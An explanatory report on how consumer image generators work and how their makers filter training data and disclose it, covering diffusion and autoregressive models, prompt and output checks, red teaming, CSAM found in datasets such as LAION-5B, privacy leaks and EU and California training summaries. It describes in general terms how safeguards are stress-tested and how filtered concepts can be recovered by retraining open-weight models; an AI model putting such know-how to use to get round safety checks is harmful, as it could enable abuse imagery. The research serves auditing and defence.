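# Safety design and training disclosure in consumer image generators

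## How a consumer image generator works and what its maker publishes

An image generator is software that produces a picture from a written description, another picture, or both. Most people now encounter one inside a product they already use for other things, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok or the software on an Apple phone. The image-generation model, which draws the picture, is only one component. A language model reads the request and passes it on, other models check the request and the result for content the company forbids, and a last step marks the file as AI-generated. When a company says its generator is safe, it is usually describing this whole system.

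ChatGPT's image generator became a mass product in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI built image output into the model that handles language. In the first week, 130 million people made more than 700 million images, according to OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, in Business Standard's *'India is now our fastest-growing market', says OpenAI COO on ChatGPT boom* (2025). By September 2026 the weekly total had passed 3 billion images, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). CIOL (2026) reported that OpenAI put the total at about 4 billion in November, when it launched the next version, Images 2.6. The November figure covers ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the models). OpenAI said the September figure covered ChatGPT Images and the API but did not mention Codex, so a little of the rise may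 come from a wider count.

Google's nearest equivalent figure is smaller. *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) gives more than 150 million images a day in August 2026, or a little over a billion a week, for the Gemini app alone. In May, Google announced that people had made over 50 billion images in total with its Nano Banana models, according to Neowin's *These 13 Google products now have more than 1 billion users each* (2026). These are all the companies' own counts. Even if they are rough, they show why small error rates matter. At 4 billion images a week, a failure that affects one image in a million happens 4,000 times a week.

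### One request, from words to picture

Suppose someone uploads a photo of two friends on a beach and types a request to remove the strangers in the background and change the sky to a sunset.

The language model receives this first and determines whether the user wants a picture and, if so, whether to edit the photo or draw a new one. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the language model in its API makes both choices unless the developer overrides them, and it also rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. xAI's documentation for the Grok image tool describes much the same arrangement.

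The system next checks the prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes language models that compare the request with the company's policy before anything reaches the image model, and a separate safety model that then examines the words and the uploaded photo together. The combined check matters for edits because a beach photo breaks no rule and the words "remove the towel" are harmless in most conversations, but together they may be an attempt to undress a stranger.

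If the request passes, the image model produces the new picture. The faster of OpenAI's two Images 2.6 models can do this in as little as six seconds at its low quality setting, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). The safety model then runs the output check on the finished picture and can still block it. If the picture of the beach at sunset passes, it gets two marks before the user sees it: a signed record in the file of how the image was made (C2PA metadata) and an invisible watermark (SynthID, from Google DeepMind).

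### How the model makes a picture

A computer represents a square image 1,024 pixels on a side as a list of about 3.1 million numbers, three colour values for each pixel. Nearly every possible list of that length looks like static on an old television. An image model has to produce one of the rare lists that look like a picture and match the user's description. Models use two main methods to do this.

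A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To train one, engineers take clean images and repeatedly add small amounts of random noise until nothing recognisable is left. Adding the noise follows a fixed procedure and involves no learning. They then train a neural network to reverse the procedure. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a network trained on 500 cat pictures, which can then turn new noise into a picture of a cat that never existed.

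The arithmetic is short. If x₀ is the clean image and ε the random noise, the spoiled image at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the first step (nearly all picture) to almost 0 at the last (nearly all noise). The network receives x_t and the step number and has to estimate ε. Training adjusts the network so as to shrink the squared difference between its estimate and the true noise. Estimating the noise is as useful as estimating the picture, since anyone who has the mixture and one ingredient can work out the other. A single estimate from pure noise would give only a blur, so the model removes part of the noise, estimates again and repeats, dozens of times in the account that *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives. Modern systems commonly do all this on a compressed version of the image and expand the result into pixels at the end, according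 to *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026).

The idea came from physics, and for some years it produced worse pictures than rival methods. *Image Generation Models* (2026) dates the improvement to a paper by Jonathan Ho and colleagues that introduced "denoising diffusion probabilistic models", the noise-estimating version described above. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 all developed from that work.

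The network learns to respond to words from captions. When a developer says it trained a model on captioned images, it means that each training image came with a text describing it, and that the network received this text, converted into numbers, along with the noisy picture at every step. The caption makes the noise easier to estimate. If the text mentions a tabby cat, for example, a grey smudge in the middle of the frame is probably fur. Over a very large number of such pairs, the network learns to link words with shapes, colours and textures. When a customer uses the product, their prompt takes the place of the caption. Many systems strengthen the prompt's effect with classifier-free guidance, in which the model makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it at each step, then exaggerates the difference between them.

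An image generator learns names the same way it learns other words, so it can draw a politician on request if its training images included many captioned photographs of that politician. It can also draw pornography if its training images included pornography.

An autoregressive image model works more like a language model, which writes a sentence by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. *SSD* (2026) describes the usual construction. An encoder divides the image into a grid and replaces each cell with the closest match from a fixed "codebook" of visual fragments, so that the picture becomes a sequence of tokens. The model learns to predict this sequence in reading order, row by row from the top. Each prediction depends on the prompt c and on all the tokens already in place:

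p(t_i | c, t_1, …, t_{i−1})

A grid of 32 by 32 cells therefore takes 1,024 successive predictions, after which a decoder turns the tokens back into pixels. Because words and image fragments are now both tokens, one network can handle words and images. This also makes editing easy to add. *OmniGen-AR* (2026) uses the same encoder for the photo to be edited and the picture to be made. The model receives the beach photo and the typed request as tokens, then predicts the tokens of the edited photo.

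Some systems combine the two methods. *MANZANO* (2025) sorts systems that handle both language and images into three groups: those that predict everything token by token, those in which a language model leaves image generation to a separate diffusion model, and those that run both processes inside one network. These categories can overlap. *X-Omni* (2025), for example, predicts image tokens autoregressively and then uses a diffusion model to turn them into pixels. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) identifies the DALL·E series as diffusion models and ChatGPT's March 2025 image generator as autoregressive. OpenAI does not state in its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 which method those generators use.

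### The harms that safeguards are meant to prevent

According to OpenAI's 2025 addendum, the new generator was riskier than DALL·E because it could transform photos that users upload, produce images that could pass for photographs, and follow detailed instructions, including those for legible text and labelled diagrams.

The first of these makes it easy to produce non-consensual intimate images, which are sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. An ordinary holiday photo is enough to make one. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), real or AI-generated, is subject to the strictest rules, and companies also have to deal with users who upload illegal images to alter them.

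Realistic images can deceive people, for example by showing a candidate taking a bribe or an explosion that never happened. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 both list more convincing deepfakes of real people, places or events as the main new danger. OpenAI does not forbid all depictions of real people. With its 2025 generator, it stopped trying to block all images of public figures, reasoning that such images are needed for satire, history and education, and it let adults who object opt out.

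Hateful and violent images are similarly difficult to judge because so much depends on context. A check that looked only for swastikas, for example, would block images meant for a history lesson. The 2025 policy generally allowed violence in fiction and art, and hateful symbols in a critical or educational context, but sought to block extremist propaganda, encouragement of self-harm and some photorealistic gore.

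The last category is dangerous instructions in the form of a picture. An infographic can carry a recipe for a toxin that a chatbot may refuse to write out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the company prompted its model for such images and asked a bioweapons expert to judge them. In a limited number of cases, the expert found the image accurate enough that it might help a novice. OpenAI therefore applied the precautions it reserves for models with high biological capability. For Images 2.5, the company instead had the model answer existing biology and cybersecurity questions by drawing its working and final answer inside an image. The model scored below OpenAI's threshold for high capability in both fields, but the company kept the biological precautions.

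### Recall, precision and red teaming

Recall and precision measure how well a check works. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 images, of which 50 break the rules, and the output check flags 60 images, including 45 violations and 15 harmless images. Recall is the share of violations that the check flags, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are violations, here 45 out of 60, or 75%. The check misses five violations and withholds 15 harmless images from users. Making the check stricter usually raises recall and lowers precision.

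In 2025 OpenAI disclosed results for a classifier that decides whether an uploaded photo shows a real-looking child. The company said it had tuned the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children, which reduces the number of children missed but increases false positives. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier missed about 3% of children (97% recall), and 20% of the images it labelled as children showed something else (80% precision), presumably often a young-looking adult.

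The choice of denominator can change how safe a system appears. In the Images 2.0 test, prompts written to draw out forbidden content produced 3,112 images in the standard mode. An automated grader judged that 685 of them broke the rules, and OpenAI's checks caught 658 of those, a recall of 96.1%. The card also reports that 99.1% of outputs were safe. Both percentages reflect the same 27 missed images, but the first is calculated from the 685 violations and the second from all 3,112 images, most of which were harmless before any checks were applied.

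Prompts like these often come from red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Before the 2025 launch, OpenAI gave access to vetted outside testers, some from the data company Scale AI, and let them devise their own ways around the safeguards. It then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test it could rerun, and added thousands of computer-written ones. Such a test is deliberately harder than everyday use, so its failure rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary users see a forbidden image. It also contains only attacks that somebody had already thought of, so it can miss new ones.

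### The documents

Most of the figures above come from system cards. A system card is a developer's own account of what a product's model can do, which safeguards surround it and how the whole system performed in tests. A model card does the same for a single model. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, where the company collects these documents, has a system card for ChatGPT Images 2.6 and a separate model card for the classifier that looks for CSAM. Companies use the two names loosely.

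The developer writes both kinds of card and decides which tests go in, and those tests change. The figures in OpenAI's April 2026 card for Images 2.0 imply that 0.9% of the images in its adversarial test were violations that the checks missed. The September card for Images 2.5 used Images 2.0 as its baseline, and the equivalent figure for Images 2.0 was 1.64%. The two cards define and count outcomes differently, and nothing suggests that the older product had got worse. Comparing results within one card is therefore much safer than comparing them between two, and comparing different companies' cards is harder still.

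A training-data summary, by contrast, is required by law. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, following a template from the European Commission's AI Office. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to post a description of their training datasets on their websites. The developer writes the document but does not choose its headings. OpenAI did choose the headings in its system card for Images 2.5, which covers training data in one paragraph.

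## Filtering the training data

In that paragraph, OpenAI mentions filters for personal information and classifiers for explicit material but gives no figures for what they removed or missed. Apple (2026) and Google DeepMind also describe their filters without numbers. Most of the measurements come from public datasets, which outsiders can search, and from OpenAI's 2022 account of how it prepared the data for DALL·E 2.

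### Collection and hash matching

Large public image datasets usually start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies much of the web. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) describes how researchers built one of the largest, DataComp CommonPool. From web snapshots dated 2014 to 2022, they extracted each image's address and its alt-text, the description that a page attaches to a picture for people who cannot see it. They downloaded 16.8 billion images and kept 12.8 billion after filtering. They then published a table of links and captions without the images, so everyone who uses the dataset has to download the images again.

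The collection stage filters out little material. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but many added such requests only after 2022, and CommonPool's download tool does not check the file. When Hong and colleagues downloaded a sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed. In about a fifth of those cases, the site refused access to an image that the original builders had been able to download.

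Developers then check the data against child-protection organisations' lists of digital fingerprints, or hashes, of images already identified as illegal. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies of a file, so it misses even a resized copy. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, summarises how an image looks, so it also matches slightly altered copies but sometimes matches a different picture. Neither kind can find an abuse image that nobody has reported.

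The best-known search of this kind covered LAION-5B, a public set of 5.8 billion links from the non-profit LAION. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched it with both kinds of hash, looked for images similar to the matches, and ran classifiers. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view any abuse images themselves. They sent matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could.

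According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the search covered more than 32 million of the dataset's entries, or about one in 180. TRT World's *AI image-generators conceal dangerous content of child exploitation* reported that the search found more than 3,200 images of suspected child sexual abuse. Outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them, a number the researchers considered a significant undercount.

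LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later. LAION (2024) compared its images with 16.2 million hashes from British and Canadian child-protection organisations and a shorter list from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. (The matches on the separate lists add up to 2,861, presumably because the lists overlap.) LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and thinks more than half of those links were already dead. But the bound covers only material on the lists, not images that nobody had reported, so it does not contradict the Stanford view that the true number was higher. LAION concluded that filters without such hash lists were not reliable enough.

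Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised the cleaned dataset and called for withdrawing models that could still produce abuse imagery. That same week, the company Runway ML took down an old, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, but many people already had it on their computers.

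In early 2026, Amazon seemed to have found the same problem on a far larger scale. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg article, reported that Amazon had sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports in 2025 after scanning data gathered for its AI models. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports that year, most of them from Amazon, up from 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC told Amazon that investigators could do nothing with its reports because the reports contained almost no information about where the images came from.

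Newspapers and politicians had already wrongly taken these figures to show a huge number of AI-generated abuse images. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn traced the confusion to a single "Generative AI" checkbox on the reporting form, which companies ticked for different reasons. Amazon ticked it when reporting hash matches in training data, and said none of the material was AI-generated.

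Most of the items Amazon flagged were not child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In an April letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) said it had flagged 1,098,047 items. Human reviewers confirmed 4,376 of them as CSAM, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. The central claim in January, that Amazon had found CSAM in data collected for training, was therefore correct, but the number of reports overstated the amount by a factor of about 250. Amazon had deliberately set its matching to be over-inclusive, and it removed all flagged items before training. It has not disclosed how many images it scanned, and the number of CSAM images the scan missed cannot be determined from a review of flagged images alone. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that their own scans had also found suspected CSAM, which they reported. Anthropic said it also scans and has had none to report.

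### Classifiers and the choice of threshold

Hash lists do not cover legal pornography or most violent images. For these, developers use a classifier, a model that scores each image, and remove everything above a chosen threshold.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains how the company built its classifiers. Staff defined each forbidden category and collected a few hundred examples that fitted the definition and a few hundred that did not. People then labelled harder cases from the full dataset, some that the classifier had flagged at a very loose setting (mostly false alarms) and others that resembled violations it had missed. For the final run, OpenAI chose a threshold that favoured recall over precision, reasoning that teaching the model more later would be easier than making it forget.

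The cost of that choice depends on how common the forbidden material is. Let N be the number of images, p the share that are bad, r the recall, and f the false-positive rate, meaning the share of good images that the classifier wrongly flags. Then

bad images left = N × p × (1 − r)

good images removed = N × (1 − p) × f

The table applies this to a billion images with invented but plausible rates.

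| Share of bad images | Recall | False-positive rate | Bad images left | Good images removed | Share of removed images that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 4% | 500,000 | 39.6 million | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 10% | 100,000 | 99 million | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 95% | 4% | 50 | 40 million | 0.002% |

In the first row, the filter discards 49 million images, about 5% of the dataset, and four in five of them are harmless. Half a million harmful images remain, roughly one in 1,900 of the images kept. The stricter setting in the second row leaves a fifth as many harmful images but removes another 59 million harmless ones. In the third row, harmful images are so rare that only about one in 42,000 removed images is harmful, which makes the flagged images useless as evidence of a crime. Amazon's scan had a similar problem, though its matches were far more precise.

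OpenAI's filter removed roughly 5% of DALL·E 2's training data, and most of what it removed was harmless. LAION published the effect of two filter settings, based on a classifier that scores how likely an image is to be unsafe, from 0 to 1. The first setting removed images that scored above 0.95 and whose text also contained suspicious keywords. These made up 1.1% of the dataset, or about 65 million entries. The second, meant to exclude most sexual content, used a threshold of 0.45 and removed 3.0%, or 176 million entries.

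Filters can miss enough unwanted images to affect what a model can produce. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, give the example of Stable Diffusion 2. Its developers excluded the images with the highest scores for sexual content from the training data, but other researchers still got the finished models to produce explicit pictures.

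The datasets used to train classifiers can also contain abuse images. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* disclosed that this was true of NudeNet, a collection researchers use to build nudity detectors. The Centre found more than 120 images of identified or known victims among over 700,000 pictures, according to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*. More than 250 academic works had used or cited the collection.

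### How filtering changed who appeared

OpenAI tested its 2022 filters by training two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version produced less explicit and violent content, but its images for the prompt "a ceo" showed almost only men, a stronger bias towards men than in the unfiltered version.

To find out why, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The word "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less. OpenAI suggested two causes: the web may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased. Its later *DALL·E 3 System Card* again mentions sexualised imagery of women and bias in the filtering classifier.

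OpenAI compensated by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Cats then make up two thirds of the remaining images, and counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance.

For real images nobody knows all the affected groups in advance, so OpenAI trained another small classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset. It gave each image x the weight

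w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak so that it would pick up the broad kinds of picture that had become scarce, since a powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule. After reweighting, the word "woman" was 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data and "man" was 1% more frequent. OpenAI acknowledged that word counts are only a proxy for what a model generates. Reweighting also left the bias of the original web data in place.

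Later researchers looked for similar effects at other steps. LAION and DataComp use OpenAI's CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, to select image-caption pairs. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), nobody had previously examined exactly how that selection changes the demographic make-up of a dataset. In *FairDeDup* (2024), Slyman, Lee and colleagues studied how removing duplicates affects social bias and proposed a way to reduce that bias.

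Creţu and colleagues measured the effect of a different filter, which removes pictures of children. Their filtered models drew older women for the prompt "mother". Those trained on a dataset of faces also had more trouble drawing a playground, probably because most of the dataset's playground pictures had children in them. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems but created others. For example, the models trained on a second, more general dataset drew fewer recognisable playgrounds.

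### Personal information

Removing private data is harder than removing pornography because the same kind of picture can be public or private. A photo of a face, for example, may come from a news article or a family blog. CommonPool's builders relied mainly on automatic face blurring, which anyone downloading the dataset can turn off.

Hong and colleagues audited a random sample of 12.8 million entries, 0.1% of CommonPool. They used software to read text inside the images, then searched that text and the captions for names and identity numbers. Many hits were false alarms, so they inspected the hits by hand. They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates, including some documents belonging to children.

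The researchers counted résumés more systematically. A keyword search yielded 3,634 images they could download, of which 805 showed legible résumés or cover letters that appeared to belong to real people. For 168 of these, the researchers matched at least three details to a person online, usually on LinkedIn. Scaling up to the whole dataset gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 such documents. The true number is probably higher, because the search relied on English keywords and excluded anyone without a public profile.

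To test the blurring, the team ran Amazon's commercial face detector on 100,000 random images and checked by hand for faces that CommonPool's tool had missed. They estimated that the full dataset contains at least 100 million images with faces the tool missed. In the builders' own test, the tool had a recall of about 90%, meaning it missed about one face in ten, which adds up to a large number across billions of pictures.

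Some private data is stored in the image file but not visible in the picture. Cameras often record the time and place there, and CommonPool's download tool extracts and keeps this information. About 102,000 images in the sample had location tags. Of the 5,000 that the researchers re-examined, 28.6% had precise coordinates.

LAION-5B had similar gaps. Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION confirmed only some of them but removed every match. Removal by request puts the work on the people in the dataset, who first have to discover that they are in it.

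### Duplicates and memorisation

An image model has memorised a picture if it can reproduce that picture almost exactly. This can infringe copyright or expose a private photo that a filter missed. Duplicates in the training data make memorisation more likely, because when the model trains repeatedly on the same image with much the same caption, reproducing it becomes an easy way to reduce error.

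Before releasing DALL·E 2, OpenAI tested whether a model would reproduce its training images. It gave the model 50,000 captions from the training data and compared each result with the original picture. A few hundred results, less than 1%, were true copies. Nearly all were simple vector graphics, and all had near-duplicates in the dataset, such as the same drawing of a clock at one, two and three o'clock.

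To find duplicates among hundreds of millions of images, OpenAI sorted similar images into 1,024 clusters and compared only images within the same cluster. Comparing every pair would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons. On a test subset, the clustering method found 85% of duplicate pairs and missed the rest because the two images were in different clusters. Repeating the process with five different clusterings raised the figure to 97%.

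Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset, far more than the content filters had. OpenAI worried that losing so many slightly different pictures would harm the model, but human judges slightly preferred the images it made after deduplication. When the company repeated its test with the same 50,000 captions, it found no copies of training images, even when it compared each result with the entire training set.

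That result is strong evidence that deduplication helps, but finding no copies in 50,000 attempts is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about six in 100,000. OpenAI also used ordinary captions and did not report deliberately trying to extract training images.

Such attempts have succeeded on other models. Hong and colleagues cite work in which Stable Diffusion and Imagen, given captions from their training data, produced images almost identical to the originals. They also cite work in which researchers recovered training images from Stable Diffusion without the captions, by training it further. There is little evidence about current consumer products. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5, for example, reports no memorisation test.

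How a developer defines a duplicate also affects which images are removed. CommonPool's builders removed repeated entries from their list of links, and they removed images that also appeared in test sets. Hong and colleagues found that 20 of their 168 confirmed résumés were duplicated across image-hosting sites. Checking web addresses alone would miss those copies.

### Captions

The final step is choosing a caption for each image. This affects what the model can connect with the image, but it doesn't remove any images. Alt-text from the web is often vague or wrong. When Creţu and colleagues had a language model look for pictures of children using captions alone, it found only 59% of them in one dataset and 68% in another, so filtering by caption would have missed many.

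Alt-text can also reveal sensitive personal information. Hong and colleagues found 142 entries that gave a person's full name along with their religion, race, ethnicity or sexual orientation. All but three included a face, and CommonPool's face-blurring tool had detected no face in 20 of those.

Developers can supplement or replace the original captions with ones written by another model, as Apple does for some of its data. A caption such as "a woman at a lectern" would omit the woman's name, which should make the image generator less able to draw her by name. However, the picture stays in the dataset, and the generator still learns what it shows.

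### Whether filtering is enough

The argument for filtering is that a model cannot draw content that was missing from its training data. The safeguard would then be part of the model, and a user could not get around it by rewording a prompt, as they might with a prompt check. OpenAI's GLIDE offers some support for this. According to Creţu and colleagues, its developers trained one version without any pictures of people and could not get it to draw a person.

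Image models can combine things that appear only separately in their training data, such as an astronaut and a horse. A model trained on family photos of children and on adult pornography may therefore be able to produce abuse images even if its training data contained none. Before the Stanford study of LAION-5B, TRT World reported, researchers who work against child abuse had thought this was the only way image models produced such images. Removing known child sexual abuse material from the training data is necessary but doesn't prevent this. OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow recommendations that include keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content.

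Creţu and colleagues tested whether removing pictures of children from the training data would work. They first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in images. The best found 93.9% of the pictures of children in one dataset but also flagged 35% of the other pictures. In a dataset of two billion images, missing about 6% of the pictures of children would leave millions of them in the data.

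The team then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge the results. The judges were less confident that the filtered models' pictures showed a child with glasses, and the children looked at least six years older on average. A user of a filtered model still needed at most 12 attempts to have a 95% chance of getting a picture of a child wearing glasses.

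The researchers also simulated a perfect filter by using a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training, so the model could not have seen it. Prompts alone never produced the character. After the researchers trained the model a little further on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 generated images showed it wearing glasses.

How much filtering achieves depends on whether the filter removes nearly every example of a concept and whether users can retrain the model. Current detectors miss too many images of children to meet the first condition. Open-weight models fail the second because users can retrain them, and Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives these models no protection. Filtering gives limited protection to models that a company keeps on its own servers.

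The experiment has limits. Adding glasses is much simpler than adding sexual content, and the researchers could not lawfully check how well the comparison holds. Their models were small and trained on at most 34 million images, although they expect larger datasets to make a filtered concept easier to recover, since more examples slip through. They also tested filtering alone, while a consumer product also checks prompts and finished images.

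Image editing further weakens the case for relying on filters. A user who uploads a photograph gives the model a particular person's face and body, whether or not the training data contained anyone like them.

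## What developers disclose about training data and architecture

Researchers could search LAION-5B for illegal images because LAION had published its list of links. Outsiders cannot search the training data behind ChatGPT's image generator or Midjourney in this way, so they depend on what the developers disclose about it.

The training-data summaries that the European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013 require usually contain more information than developers' system cards and model cards. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026), for instance, names the crawler that gathered the images (Bingbot), gives the months it ran, and puts the total at more than a billion. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers the generator Muse Image, which Meta trained partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

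Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers version 8 of its models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, including the image models. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes the data for FLUX 3. The company plans an open-weight version, according to *FLUX 3 Model Overview*, a page written by a Hugging Face user.

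The tables below compare these documents with OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5, Apple's January 2026 California summary, and Apple's June 2026 post about its new models.

| Developer | Data sources | Datasets named | Number of images | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public internet, partner companies, users, trainers and researchers | None | No figure | None |
| Google | Public and private datasets, web crawling, users, synthetic data, Google's own operations and staff | None | A size band | Knowledge cut-off January 2025 |
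| Apple | Web crawling, licensed and purchased data, open-source data, user studies, synthetic data | None | "Trillions" of data points of all kinds | Images since 2020, still collecting |
| Meta | Public data, licensed and other third-party data, web crawling, Facebook and Instagram, synthetic data | None | No count; images and video together exceed 10 trillion tokens | Up to April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Public datasets, licensed and other private data, web crawling, synthetic data | Wikipedia | More than 1 billion | Crawled February 2024 to May 2026 |
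| Midjourney | Public datasets, licensed and other private data, web crawling, users, synthetic data | None | More than 1 billion | Crawled since 2023 |
| Black Forest Labs | Public datasets, licensed and other private data, users, synthetic data; no crawling | Egocentric-100K | More than 1 billion | Latest data June 2026 |

| Developer | Licensed share | User content | Filtering | Architecture | Parameter count |
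|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No figure | Yes | Personal information, harmful and explicit content | None | No figure |
| Google | No figure | Yes, including Gemini chats | Duplicates, quality, safety | Image models "based on" Gemini 3 models | No figure |
| Apple | No figure | No private data or interactions | Identity and card numbers, unsafe content, spam, duplicates | A few features, no type | No figure |
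| Meta | No figure | Yes | Cleaning, filtering and ratings, without details | Not covered | Not covered |
| Microsoft | No figure | No | Sensitive content, watermarks, duplicates, quality | Not covered | Not covered |
| Midjourney | No figure | Yes | Duplicates, quality, safety, sensitive personal information | Not covered | Not covered |
| Black Forest Labs | No figure | Yes, unless the user opts out | Personal information, duplicates, quality, safety | Diffusion transformer, according to the Hugging Face overview | Not covered |

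"Not covered" is a weaker finding than "none" because the EU form has no field for architecture or parameter count, and a developer may describe them elsewhere. A diffusion transformer, the type listed for FLUX 3, is a diffusion model that uses the same kind of neural network as a language model.

At least five of the seven developers bought or licensed some of their data, but none discloses what share was licensed. A company that owns or licenses all its data can easily be more exact. Getty Images (2026), which licenses stock photographs, says it trained its own generator on 479 million images, all licensed. Adobe has long marketed its Firefly generator as trained on licensed pictures and works out of copyright. It published its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) for Firefly Image Model 5 in November 2025, a month after the model reached the EU market.

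xAI has published EU summaries for its language model Grok 4.5 and for a Grok voice model. They appear in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list kept by a research group at Trinity College Dublin. The list has no entry for a Grok image model, either among the published summaries or among the missing ones. It has no entry for any Apple model either.

### What the size figures mean

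The EU form offers three size bands for images: under 1 million, 1 million to 1 billion, and over 1 billion. The top band starts at about a sixth of the size of LAION-5B, a dataset developers were using years ago. Microsoft, Midjourney and Black Forest Labs all selected the top band, but their datasets could still differ in size by a factor of ten or more.

The same thing has happened with text. In *EU AI Act*, Maynard compared summaries from Google, Meta and Microsoft and found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark were both in the top band for text, above 10 trillion tokens. Maynard concludes that the bands are only fine enough to distinguish a small or old model from a large modern one.

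Meta merged images and video into one category, "Perception", and gave its size in tokens instead of using the image bands. If each image took 1,024 tokens, 10 trillion tokens would be about 10 billion images, but an unknown part of the total is video.

Midjourney's figures are hard to reconcile. The company ticked "more than 1 billion images" and "less than 1 billion tokens" of text. It describes that text as annotations and captions, but a billion captions of ten tokens each would come to 10 billion tokens. Either most of the images have no caption or Midjourney counted the captions as part of the image data. The second seems more likely, since the company lists "textual metadata associated with images" under images.

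### OpenAI's paragraph on data

OpenAI's April 2026 card for Images 2.0 has no section on training data. The card for Images 2.5, published on OpenAI's site on 8 September, has four sentences on the subject.

The first lists where the data came from: the public internet, third parties that work with OpenAI, and "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". It begins "Like OpenAI's other models", and nothing in it is specific to pictures. A reader cannot tell whether the user-provided information includes photos that people upload to ChatGPT for editing, which are often private pictures of friends and family.

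The other three sentences are about filtering, and in them OpenAI carefully claims only that its filters "reduce" personal information and "help prevent or reduce" the use of harmful content. This wording is probably accurate, since the detectors in published studies miss many images. But the sentences contain no figures, unlike OpenAI's 2022 account of the DALL·E 2 filters.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the built-in knowledge of Images 2.0 was last updated in December. OpenAI says in *EU AI Act*, a help page for customers, that it publishes the summaries EU law requires. AI Accountability Lab lists one for Images 2.0 and another for Flare, one of the two Images 2.5 models. The EU form requires OpenAI to choose a size range for images and to answer yes or no on licensing, crawling and user data, which is more than the system card contains.

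OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its information also applies to later releases in the same model's life cycle. The lack of a separate summary for a new version therefore does not always mean that OpenAI has broken the rules.

### Google's chain of model cards

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) is the model card for Nano Banana 2, published under the model's formal name. Under "Training Dataset", Google DeepMind wrote that the model is based on Gemini 3 Flash and referred readers to that model's card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, in a sentence that mistakenly mentions Gemini 3 Pro Image. The sentence was probably copied, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) contains an almost identical one.

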